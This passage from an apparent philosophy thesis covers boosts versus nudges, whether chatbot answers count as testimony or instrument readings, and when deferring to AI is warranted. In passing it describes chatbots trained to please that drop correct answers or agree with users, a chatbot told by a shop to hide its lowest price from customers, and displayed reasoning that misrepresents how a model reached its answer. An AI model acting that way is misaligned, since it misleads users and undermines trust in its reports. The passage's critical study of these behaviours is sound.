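| Study 2a | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Study 2b | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warnings left most of the advantage of targeting in place. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had a negligible effect, meaning less than about 0.13 points. This threshold is generous, since targeting added only about 0.15 to 0.22 points, and in the last study the warning may have removed over a third of the advantage. But people can evidently know that an advertisement is aimed at them and still find it persuasive. Some may even have taken the warning as a sign that the advertisement suited them.

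A warning is not a boost, and someone who spots the targeting herself might react differently from someone who is warned about it. Carrella and colleagues suggest testing the two together. Until someone does, it is unclear how much the skill of spotting targeting protects people.

Another boost teaches people how to judge websites. In *Beyond Nudging*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Hertwig describes research by Sam Wineburg, who asked Stanford students and academics which websites were credible. They did little better than chance, because they studied the text, the references and the design. Professional fact-checkers instead opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site. People can learn this habit, known as lateral reading.

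Herzog and Hertwig list how to help people deal with large language models as a question for future research. Lateral reading is an obvious boost to try for the confident chatbot, since a user who looks up its claims elsewhere no longer has to judge them by its tone. It would do less for the user of the one-sided chatbot, who has already checked several facts and found them correct. She needs the habit of asking what the other candidate's supporters would say.

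### Boosts that work without thought

Some boosts are meant to become automatic. Drivers who open the car door with the nearer hand may hit a passing cyclist. The Dutch Reach is the habit of using the other hand, which makes the driver turn and see the road behind. Hertwig suggests tying a ribbon to the door handle as a reminder until the movement becomes routine. The habit then protects cyclists partly because the driver no longer has to remember it.

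People can also nudge themselves. The app One Sec makes its users wait a few seconds before opening any app they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, users were opening those apps 57 per cent less often. The delay works much like a nudge from a government or company, but the user chose it and can remove it.

One Sec also shows that a lasting effect is an unreliable sign of a boost. If a user deletes the app, her old habits may return, just as they might after a nudge is removed, but she still knows how to put an obstacle in her own way. An effect can also last without improving anyone's skills. Herzog and Hertwig mention evidence that regularly eating food high in fat and sugar makes people like low-fat food less. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that a nudge becomes a boost if it leaves behind a routine that survives its removal. This is too generous unless the routine also helps people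 decide better.

Whether a routine helps people depends on where they use it. Suppose a seller who has copied a medical association's seal onto his bottles pays for a video that teaches shoppers to look for that seal. Viewers watch willingly, understand the advice and remember it for years. The advice is good for every bottle except his. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff could deny that the video is a boost, because the seller hides its real purpose. But that answer relies largely on the teacher's honesty, which would also distinguish honest nudges from dishonest ones.

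### The limits of boosting

Boosts demand more of people than most nudges do. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that a boost is unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to learn it, and that boosts could therefore widen inequalities. Many boosts take only minutes or a few hours to learn, and almost any driver can learn the Dutch Reach. But few studies have followed people for long or tested boosts outside the laboratory, so it is uncertain how many people use what they have learned. No one can train for every decision, either. A short course wouldn't teach a shopper to test a food supplement herself, so she would still have to rely on someone else's word.

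Teaching people to protect themselves can also become an excuse for not protecting them. Credit card companies have campaigned for financial literacy lessons, and Herzog and Hertwig say this can be seen as an attempt to avoid regulation. They recommend combining boosts with regulation and other measures, partly because laws are slow to change.

A manipulator can also imitate a cue that people have been trained to trust. Lateral reading is useful because a professional-looking website is easy to fake, but if enough people read laterally, dishonest groups would have a reason to set up several websites that vouch for one another. Short videos that expose tricks such as emotional language and scapegoating have improved people's ability to recognise manipulation in experiments and on YouTube. Yet someone who has learned to distrust emotional language may be more easily deceived by a calm liar.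 Natural frequencies are less vulnerable because they are a method of calculation rather than a cue, but they do not help if the numbers are false.

### Whether influencing fast thinking is manipulative in itself

Influencing people's fast thinking isn't always manipulative. A driving instructor who drills a pupil in the Dutch Reach does it without manipulating her. A critic could reply that the pupil agreed to the training after thinking about it, and that influencing fast thinking without such agreement is manipulative. But someone who shouts "Look out!" makes a pedestrian jump back before he has time to think, and nobody would say he was manipulated, even though he agreed to nothing and learned no skill.

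So influencing fast thinking is not in itself manipulative, and the distinction between steering and teaching doesn't tell us which influence is. An employer who honestly picks a good default rate steers workers without manipulating them, and the seller's video teaches shoppers something true as part of a fraud. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff have a stronger case for the more modest claim that boosts generally respect people's autonomy more than nudges do, because people have to understand a boost and choose to use it.

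Their distinction also suggests a useful check on nudges: whether people would choose differently if they were better at deciding. After a course on pensions, workers at the firm that set a 3 per cent pension rate for their benefit would probably choose much the same rate, while many at the firm that set it to save money would probably raise theirs. The mammogram letters do badly on this check even if the clinics mean well, because Gigerenzer expects that fewer women would attend if they understood the figures.

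## Whether an AI system can testify or is only an instrument

The argument that people can reasonably take someone's word was about human speakers. On several accounts, a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to her hotel even if she knows nothing about his record. Relying on a thermometer she found in a ditch would be less sensible. If a chatbot's answer is testimony, a user may perhaps believe it unless something seems wrong, but if it is an instrument reading, she first needs some idea of how often such readings are right.

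Whether an AI system can testify affects how far the objection to the bypassing test applies to AI, because premise 2 of the objection rests partly on the claim that trusting speakers is rational. If default trust is rational only when the speaker is a person, a user who believes something only because a chatbot gave it as an answer may be reasoning badly. Reductionists see less difference between the two cases, because they think hearers need grounds for trusting people too.

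### A thermometer, a station announcement and a chatbot

It helps to compare a chatbot with two simpler sources of information.

| | Thermometer | Recorded station announcement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | None | None in the loudspeaker, but railway staff know the timetable | Disputed, and perhaps nobody else believes the answer either |
| Intention | The maker wants it to show the temperature | Staff want passengers to learn the times | Developers have general aims but seldom intend a particular answer |
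| Answerability | The maker answers for faults | The railway answers for errors | It can defend or withdraw an answer, but only people and companies can bear the blame |
| Response to questions | None | None | It answers them and gives reasons |

Elizabeth Fricker calls station announcements "fake testimony". But according to *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020), she thinks passengers who discover that a machine is speaking still have their basis for belief, because the announcement relays what someone knows. The announcement is like a letter in this respect. A chatbot's answer, however, may be a sentence that nobody has ever written or believed, so there may be no one whose knowledge it relays.

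Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, which language models lack. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the more common view that the sentences have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot asserts them. A true sentence is enough for most users' purposes. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol may not care whether anyone has asserted the answer.

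### Taking responsibility for the truth

Assurance views of testimony give the clearest reason for excluding machines. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* argues that a person who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust.

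Peter Graham illustrates the difference in a review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words*. If a man gets up and walks to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, his guest has evidence that there is beer in it. But the man has promised nothing. If he tells the guest that there is beer in the fridge, the guest can complain if there is none. As Graham reconstructs the view, the hearer can then reason as follows:

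1. The speaker has freely given me a right to complain if this is false or if he cannot justify it.
2. He would probably not have done so without good grounds.
3. So there are probably good grounds for believing it.

Sanford Goldberg holds that only a being we can assess as rational and responsible can testify, and that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, lists the claim that machines can't be held responsible as one of three common reasons for denying that they can testify. The others are that machines lack intentions and that they cannot be objects of trust, since they can disappoint people but not betray them.

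Current chatbots give some reason to doubt this view. If a friend challenges something a user learned from a chatbot, the user can put the challenge to the chatbot, much as she might refer the friend to a colleague who had told her. The chatbot may defend the answer, cite evidence or admit a mistake. But it loses nothing by doing so, whereas a colleague who often has to apologise loses credibility and so has a reason to be careful next time. A chatbot trained to please may also withdraw a correct answer because the user objected, which falls short of taking responsibility for what it said.

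Assurance views have problems even when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an eavesdropper who hears someone tell a friend that the ice cream shop is open. The speaker has assured only the friend, but the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. The entry also points out that Hinchman's definition of telling requires thinking about what other people think about one's intentions. Most children cannot do this until they are five or six, yet younger children seem to learn from what their parents tell them.

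According to Graham, Moran thinks that the eavesdropper and the friend have the same reason, because both know that the speaker is open to complaint. Similarly, drivers expect each other to keep roughly to the speed limit, although only the police can enforce it. This is a good answer, but it makes the speaker's responsibility valuable to hearers mainly because it encourages the speaker to be careful, and something else could do that too. If a company had to compensate users for every false answer its chatbot gave about medicines, users would have a similar reason to trust those answers, whether or not the chatbot could take responsibility for anything.

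### Reliable words without belief

Jennifer Lackey argues that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from her beliefs. In Lackey's best-known example, Stella, a creationist who teaches biology, does not believe in evolution but teaches what the textbooks say because she thinks she should keep her religion out of the classroom. Her pupils seem to learn from her that humans evolved from earlier species, although she does not know this herself. On Lackey's view, they can learn it because Stella's statements are reliable, even if her beliefs are not.

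If Stella's pupils can learn from a teacher who does not believe what she says, it is hard to see why users could not learn from a chatbot that believes nothing. Lackey's definition of testimony also seems to leave room for machines, because it includes acts of communication that a hearer reasonably takes to convey information, even if no speaker intended them to. But Freiman notes that Lackey limits testimony to persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction needs a separate defence, because the reliability of Stella's words explains what her pupils learn.

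Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, suggests that listeners still care what the speaker thinks. If Stella's pupils discovered why she rejects evolution, some might come to doubt it too, so their trust may have depended partly on what they thought she believed. He adds that people who conscientiously teach what they do not believe are much rarer than liars and flatterers, so it is reasonable for hearers to reject statements that speakers do not believe.

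This is a fair point about human speakers such as Stella, who is reliable because she is committed to teaching the textbook, but a chatbot's reliability depends on its training. Raters who check its answers might make it reliable, as Stella's commitment does for her, while raters who reward whatever sounds good would make it more like Zimmerman's flatterer. So Lackey's approach could count some chatbots as testifying and not others, or count one chatbot as testifying about chemistry but not about local restaurants.

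Even if a chatbot's answers count as testimony, users would not be entitled to believe them by default. On Lackey's view, hearers need some positive reason to accept any testimony.

### Reading an instrument

Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one that a person forms by relying on an instrument's output. Ernest Sosa's account requires that the instrument be reliable and that the person have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past success or another person's recommendation. Sosa treats testimony as a special case of instrument-based belief, with language as the instrument. If he is right, chatbots and people differ less than the debate suggests, although he thinks we need a rational basis for trusting either.

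Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly reliable. Even atomic clocks drift, and the standard second comes from a weighted average of several of them. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that someone who glances at a clock usually concludes only that it is *about* five to two, and a slightly inaccurate clock is good enough for that. Iizuka also argues that stability matters more than accuracy. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to someone who knows to subtract ten minutes, while one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

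Chatbots fit this account poorly because they answer so many kinds of question. A thermometer measures only temperature, so its accuracy in March is good evidence of its accuracy in April. But a chatbot's accuracy on European capitals is little evidence of its accuracy on drug doses. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question or with what the user seems to hope for, whereas a thermometer's reading does not depend on the user's hopes.

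Chatbots also give reasons, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose a student asks whether there is a largest prime number, and the chatbot replies with a short proof that there is not. If she follows each step, her belief rests on the proof and no longer on the chatbot. Neither an instrument reading nor bare testimony can give her this kind of basis for a belief. But most users don't check the reasons, and many could not, so they often take the reasons as one more sign that the answer is right.

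### New categories and how the user takes an answer

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, concludes that such beliefs are neither testimony-based nor instrument-based. Theories of testimony assume a human source, while theories of instruments deal with signs such as a needle on a dial, not with sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for content that comes in natural language from a non-human source. A year later Freiman added the concept of AI-testimony, which has three conditions: the output expresses a proposition, no human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it seems to the hearer much like human speech.

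The new categories avoid attributing minds to machines, but Iizuka points out that Freiman has not explained when a technology-based belief is justified. A user who learns that her belief belongs to a third category still doesn't know whether to keep it.

Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the person treats the source. Someone who takes an output at face value regards the source as a testifier. Someone who interprets it as a sign of something else regards the source as an instrument, even if the source is human. Iizuka mentions the story that Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks and, instead of believing him, took the recommendation as a sign that the market was about to fall and sold his own stocks.

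People can use chatbots in the same way. In 2023 Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for a technical term in philosophy. A translator who had noticed the pattern could correct the word, much as the owner of the fast clock subtracts ten minutes. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the approach still works for any error that follows a pattern the user has learned.

Users who take answers at face value can still reject some of them. Iizuka offers a simple model of this. Let a be the probability that an answer is true, and b the probability that the user correctly judges whether it is true. If she believes only the answers she judges to be true, the probability that one of her beliefs is true is:

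ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Suppose a chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false, so about 93 per cent of what she believes is true. But if she judged correctly only 54 per cent of the time, as people do on average when they try to detect lies, the figure would be about 64 per cent, hardly better than if she believed everything. Spotting a chatbot's errors is a different task from spotting lies, and people may be better or worse at it. Iizuka warns that users who unconsciously see a chatbot as human may look for the wrong signs.

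The taxonomy is helpful because it separates what a chatbot is from how a person uses it, but it does not determine which way the person should use it. That depends on whether the chatbot's answers are reliable and how well the person can interpret or filter them.

### Treating the chatbot as a testifier for the sake of argument

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, accepts that current AI systems probably cannot testify but proposes to model them as if they could. Physicists learn about one system by studying another that resembles it, and Bell thinks philosophers can similarly use what they know about human speakers to answer questions about chatbots. He thinks inventing new concepts is less useful and sometimes harmful. For example, suppose a student has several chatbots each write an essay and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realizes that a chatbot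 wrote it but still learns something from it about the Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's conditions, although it raises the same questions.

Bell adapts three conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher Mary Hesse:

1. The human speaker and the AI system share some observable features.
2. In the human case, those features produce or justify the property we are interested in, such as deserving to be believed.
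3. No known difference between the two would break this connection in the AI system.

Suppose two chatbots disagree and a user has to choose between them. With two human experts, she would look at their track records, their interests and what other experts think. Bell argues that the same considerations apply to chatbots, because they bear on which source is more likely to be right, and the differences between people and machines do not change that. This seems correct for track records. A source that has answered 95 of 100 similar questions correctly is a better guide than one that has answered 70, whether each is a person or a machine.

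Trusting an answer because two sources agree on it works less well with chatbots than with people. If two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may make the same errors. If each is also right 80 per cent of the time and they always give the same answer, they are still right only 80 per cent of the time when they agree. Human experts can share teachers and textbooks too, but the user may have a better idea of which ones do.

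Bell's comparison of an expert's assertion to an output marked as highly confident is another weak point, because he also says that human testifiers are vulnerable to the consequences of what they say and AI systems are not. Since a chatbot cannot lose face, its confident tone may not meet the third condition. The model therefore cannot by itself justify giving a chatbot the default trust that people give a stranger. This doesn't refute Bell, who accepts that each analogy needs checking.

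In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument: language models can count as credible experts in limited circumstances, but prominent theories of testimony do not justify trusting them immediately and automatically. A person can also be an expert without deserving default trust, as when Joan, who knows about Japanese prints, is selling one.

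### Whether something that cannot testify can manipulate

A hotel owner connects a terrace thermometer to the hotel's website but sets it to send readings only on days above 25 degrees. Every reading is accurate, but tourists who look at the page conclude that the weather is always warm, and book rooms. The thermometer cannot testify, yet the owner has used it to manipulate the tourists. The one-sided chatbot works in much the same way, so people can manipulate others through a chatbot even if it is only an instrument.

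One reason to deny that a chatbot can itself be a manipulator is that manipulation requires an aim, which an instrument does not have. The philosopher Billy Wheeler proposes that a machine can testify if it can deceive people or withhold information depending on the situation. On this view, anything able to manipulate people by deceiving them could also testify. Iizuka doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT could deceive or withhold information in this way. But a shop can now instruct a chatbot to hide its lowest price from customers and reveal it to staff, and the chatbot will do so. By Wheeler's standard the chatbot could then testify, though one might still say that the aim belongs to the shop.

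Other philosophers' reason for denying that chatbots testify makes chatbots look more like manipulators. *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, a University of Kent research project description, reports that many philosophers regard AI output as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit too, so a chatbot might manipulate people because it lacks the concern for truth that testimony requires. But that lack isn't enough for manipulation, since an ordinary thermometer has no concern for truth either and nobody thinks it manipulates anyone. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, while an answer shaped by users' approval may depend more on what they like to hear than on the facts.

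Moran observes that a detective who learns that someone left a footprint to make him believe something will usually stop trusting it. Moran uses this against the idea that telling merely supplies evidence, since speakers always intend their words to have an effect. Graham replies that whether the evidence loses its value depends on why the person left it. When a hiker deliberately leaves clear footprints to show her friends the way, her intention makes them better evidence. The same is true of training. Whether or not a chatbot can testify, users have more reason to believe it if they learn that the company rewarded it for correct answers, and less if they learn that the company rewarded only approval.

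### Whether speech invites the wrong kind of trust

Freiman and Miller mention an 86-year-old British woman who began her Google searches with "please" and ended them with "thank you" because she thought someone at Google's headquarters handled them. Few chatbot users make that mistake, but many treat chatbots in ways they would never treat a thermometer. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive. This is how people treat a speaker, and Petruzella thinks the design of chatbots encourages it, because they converse, use the first person and apologize. The evidence is mostly everyday observation rather than surveys, so it doesn't show how common the attitude is or how much it affects what people believe.

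Part of this manner comes from a later stage of training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced language models' statements about their own minds and found that their standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text used in initial training, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. This later training also made first-person AI language the default. Šekrst argues that models' statements about their own minds are evidence only if they meet conditions of reference and causation. By a similar test, a chatbot's "I'm sure" is evidence only if its cause varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

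So there is a good case that speech-like output encourages misplaced trust. An apology from a person suggests that she regrets the mistake and will try to avoid another. A chatbot can apologise and then repeat the error in its next conversation. If a company keeps the apologies because users find them reassuring, they are cues that exist because of their effect on users, so they fail the repaired validity criterion.

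The opposing argument is that users can check a chatbot through conversation in ways that neither instruments nor most people allow. A user can ask for the evidence, request the best argument against an answer, or ask the same question ten times in slightly different words. Iizuka notes that it would be rude to test a person like this, and that millions of users can share what they learn about one chatbot's habits. A user who does these things may have better grounds for trusting the chatbot than the traveller has for trusting the stranger.

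But the conversation helps a user only if it gives her something she can test, such as a reference she can look up or a calculation she can repeat. If she asks the confident chatbot to justify its answer, a fluent explanation may make her more certain without making the answer more likely to be true.

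## When deferring to an AI system is warranted

Even if we can't settle whether a chatbot's answers count as testimony, its user must still choose whether to believe them, weigh them against her own opinion or ignore them. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about human experts. The two main rules they propose differ on what a person should do with the reasons she already has.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

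The preemption view comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political and legal authority. Raz thought that a legitimate authority serves people because they comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by working everything out for themselves. They get this benefit only if they let the directive replace their own assessment. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz applying the idea to expert advice and saying that a person benefits from the advice only if she lets it preempt her own assessment of the evidence.

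The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed the idea for beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons on the matter, rather than simply being added to them. The person must first judge conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by trying to work it out herself, so this is not blind obedience.

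On the rival total-evidence view, a person should weigh an expert's opinion as strong evidence alongside everything else she knows. Suppose a doctor says that a patient's rash is a reaction to penicillin, but the patient thinks she remembers the rash starting before she took the first tablet. On the total-evidence view, her memory still counts as evidence, even if the doctor's opinion outweighs it, whereas on a strict preemption view she should set her memory aside.

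If the preemption view is right, people sometimes reason best by disregarding their own arguments about a question. That would be an especially clear case of rational belief without deliberation, so the view would strongly support premise 2 of the objection to the bypassing test.

### Two sources that disagree

The main argument for preemption is about track records. In Raz's example, a financial adviser is better than an investor at picking shares. If the investor sometimes overrules the adviser, the investor's results will be worse overall than if she always followed the advice.

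The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a user answers 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 90 per cent correctly, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

- both are right on 630;
- only the AI is right on 270;
- only the user is right on 70;
- both are wrong on 30.

The user and the AI disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right on 270 of them, or about 79%. The user gets 900 questions right if she always defers, but only 800 if she sticks to her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random.

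Under both rules, she gives the AI's answer every time, since a user who weighs the two opinions correctly will find the AI's to be stronger evidence. But the rules differ in how confident she should be. When she and the AI agree, the AI's answer is right in 630 of 660 cases, or 95 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they disagree. A user who disregards her own opinion has to be 90 per cent confident in both cases.

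This matters when the user can also suspend judgement, an option the philosopher Arnon Keren raised against Zagzebski's use of Raz's argument. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false one loses 5 and suspending judgement scores 0. If she always believes the AI, she averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 points per question. If she believes it only when she has reached the same answer herself, and otherwise suspends judgement, she averages 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48.

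Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that people should then do the same. But an AI that decides when to say "I don't know" without hearing the user's opinion cannot take her disagreement into account. If the user tells it her opinion first, a chatbot trained to please may agree with her. So the total-evidence view seems right about how confident she should be, although preemption is a good rule for choosing an answer when she knows only her own track record and the AI's.

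Some philosophers, including Trent Dougherty, doubt that preemption is possible, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs closer study. Jurors have a similar difficulty when a judge tells them to disregard something they have heard. But a user can adopt a policy of going with the AI's answer whatever she privately thinks, and the track-record argument supports that policy.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

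Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks that trust between people gives human authority something extra. McMyler objects to calling any source an authority merely because people would do well to believe what it believes. In Raz's sense, authority is a power that someone exercises by an act such as giving an order, and a gardener who copies her neighbour's methods is not obeying the neighbour. But this objection concerns the word "authority", and the gardener may still be wise to copy her neighbour.

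In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) follows the philosopher Rico Hauswald in thinking that some AI systems may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities. Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority is much better placed than another person on some subject, and is therefore able and prepared to help her reach a goal such as forming true beliefs. The person must also correctly believe this about the authority. Some other definitions require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for its judgements. Hauswald's functional definition depends on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge.

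Lange thinks we should reject any definition of authority that excludes AI systems, because it is so plausible that they already serve as authorities. This will not persuade those who deny that AI systems play that role. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be genuine experts and can at most have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility for what they tell people.

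These objections affect whether AI deserves the respect people give a good doctor, but they matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a mole is cancerous. If a system that bears no responsibility is right more often than any doctor she could consult, she has good reason to accept its answer, and who compensates her for a mistake is a separate question.

### Lange's rule for deferring

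Lange rejects preemption for AI on three grounds. Each is an objection also raised against preemption by human authorities, and Lange claims that AI makes each problem worse.

An authority may have overlooked something the user knows. A long record of success could lead users to assume that an AI system has already considered everything relevant.

People in a misguided community may also be unable to reassess the authorities it has taught them to trust. Lange thinks this inability is harder to notice when software also selects what people see, and when the authority shows no hesitation or self-doubt.

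Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief, and an opaque system may leave them without any others. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, criticised Zagzebski's rule for requiring people to replace all their previous reasons. Lange's example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it. This problem fits software that labels a scan "malignant" better than a chatbot that explains its answers, although the explanation may not reflect how the chatbot reached them.

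Lange's alternative is that a user should defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

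Suppose an AI system marks a shadow on a scan as a tumour. The radiologist knows that the patient once had surgery at that spot, but the system had no access to that information. Under the fourth condition, she should reconsider, by weighing the surgical scar against the system's finding or by giving the system the information.

The rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own opinion makes no difference to what she believes. Defenders of preemption also allow exceptions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a limited version on which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a narrow range of cases. Zagzebski accepts that a church member may conclude that her church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching. The remaining disagreement is mainly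 over the fourth condition, which lets a person's reasons about the question itself count against the authority. The radiologist's case makes that condition hard to reject.

### Telling easy questions from hard ones

An average can conceal big differences between questions. Suppose the AI system gets its 90 per cent by answering 97.5 per cent correctly on the easy 80 per cent of questions and 60 per cent correctly on the rest:

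0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.90

The user still gets 70 per cent right on both kinds. If she defers only on the easy questions, she scores:

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.92

The figure of 79 per cent for disagreements was also an average over easy and hard questions. When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right 94 per cent of the time on easy questions but only 39 per cent on hard ones, so the user should trust her own answer on the hard ones.

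But the two extra points depend on telling the two kinds apart. Suppose she sorts each question correctly with probability c, whichever kind it is, and defers when she thinks it is easy. Her score is then:

0.68 + 0.24c

If she sorts 80 per cent of the questions correctly as easy or hard (c = 0.8), she scores 0.87, which is worse than the 0.90 she would get by always deferring. To beat 0.90, she has to sort about 92 per cent correctly. The threshold is this high because wrongly overruling the AI on an easy question lowers her chance of being right by 27.5 percentage points, while wrongly deferring on a hard one lowers it by 10, and easy questions are four times as common.

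The standard is less strict for experts. A specialist who answered 90 per cent of the hard questions correctly could score 0.96 by sorting perfectly, so she could make more sorting mistakes and still meet the standard.

This is a problem for anyone who applies Lange's conditions too readily. An overconfident user will often think she knows something the AI missed. The conditions help only if they point to questions on which the system is weak, as they probably do in the radiologist's case. General advice to "think critically" about AI answers could make a person less accurate if it leads her to reject good and bad answers alike.

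### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

To find out where a system is weak, a user needs evidence she can assess without expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of his criteria apply to AI better than others do.

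A novice can rarely judge an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise. He is more cautious about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Answering every objection loses most of its value as a sign of expertise with chatbots, which can produce a plausible rebuttal to almost anything, though an argument that the user can check for herself keeps all its value. The reasoning that some models display before an answer has a similar weakness. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that this reasoning does not always represent how the model reached its answer, and that users often see only a summary of it.

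**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement may add nothing. Let X and Y be two sources that both say a claim is true. How strongly their joint verdict supports the claim depends on a ratio:

P(X and Y say so | true) / P(X and Y say so | false) = [P(X says so | true) / P(X says so | false)] × [P(Y says so | true, X says so) / P(Y says so | false, X says so)]

The last factor measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is a guru's follower who repeats whatever X says, the factor equals 1, which means Y adds nothing, and neither would a thousand such followers. It also equals 1 if Y sometimes disagrees with X but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

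Two chatbots that always give the same answer are in the same position, but models may also share only some of their errors. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the second agrees with the first on 95 per cent of the questions the first gets right and on 55 per cent of those it gets wrong. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent if their errors were independent. A user seldom knows how much two models' errors overlap. An answer obtained in a different way, such as from a laboratory test or a printed reference book, is usually a better check than another chatbot's answer.

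Academic degrees and professional licences show a novice that other experts have approved someone. The nearest equivalents for AI are benchmark results, clinical trials and approval by regulators. These appraisals vary in quality. A systematic review cited by Lack and colleagues found that very few of the studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians were designed in a way that could show it. This does not mean that the systems themselves were poor. A user also needs to check that the appraisal covers the version she is using and the kind of question she is asking.

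*Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) argues that criteria like Goldman's extend our trust instead of replacing it. This is plainly true of appraisals, because a patient who relies on a regulator's approval has to trust the regulator. It is less true of a track record she can check herself.

**Interests.** Goldman describes a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, since companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but a reader would be unwise to ignore who sponsored a study.

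Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they are free of social and economic pressure. But the companies that provide these systems do face such pressure, and they can train or instruct a chatbot to keep users talking, promote the company's own products or avoid offending advertisers.

A conflict of interest can at least show a user where to be careful. Suppose a health chatbot correctly answers 95 per cent of 900 general questions, but only 45 per cent of 100 questions about products that its provider sells. Overall, it gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right, or 90 per cent. Suppose also that a user would get 70 per cent of the product questions right on her own. If she relies on the chatbot only for the general questions, she will get 925 right instead of 900. She needs no medical knowledge to tell the two kinds of question apart.

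Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who is repeatedly right probably has knowledge that others lack.

Of these criteria, this one applies best to AI. A user can ask a chatbot many questions whose answers she already knows or will soon find out, and researchers can do the same on a much larger scale. But a small test is weak evidence of reliability. A system that errs one time in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. If only a fifth of the questions are hard, a test of 20 will include about four of them, too few to show how well the system handles hard questions. There are also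 many questions whose answers an ordinary user can never check. For example, she may not find out whether an investment that lost money was unwise or just unlucky.

So the criteria that remain useful are those that depend least on how a source presents itself. Lack and colleagues propose a compatible test, under which people may legitimately treat a tool as an authority for a task if they understand well enough what it does and doesn't do. A researcher can let a chatbot summarise articles she has chosen, provided she knows that it does not verify them or find the ones she missed, and she checks the summary against the originals. This standard seems reasonable as long as "understand" does not mean knowing how the system works internally, since few people know that even about their calculators.

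### Measuring appropriate reliance

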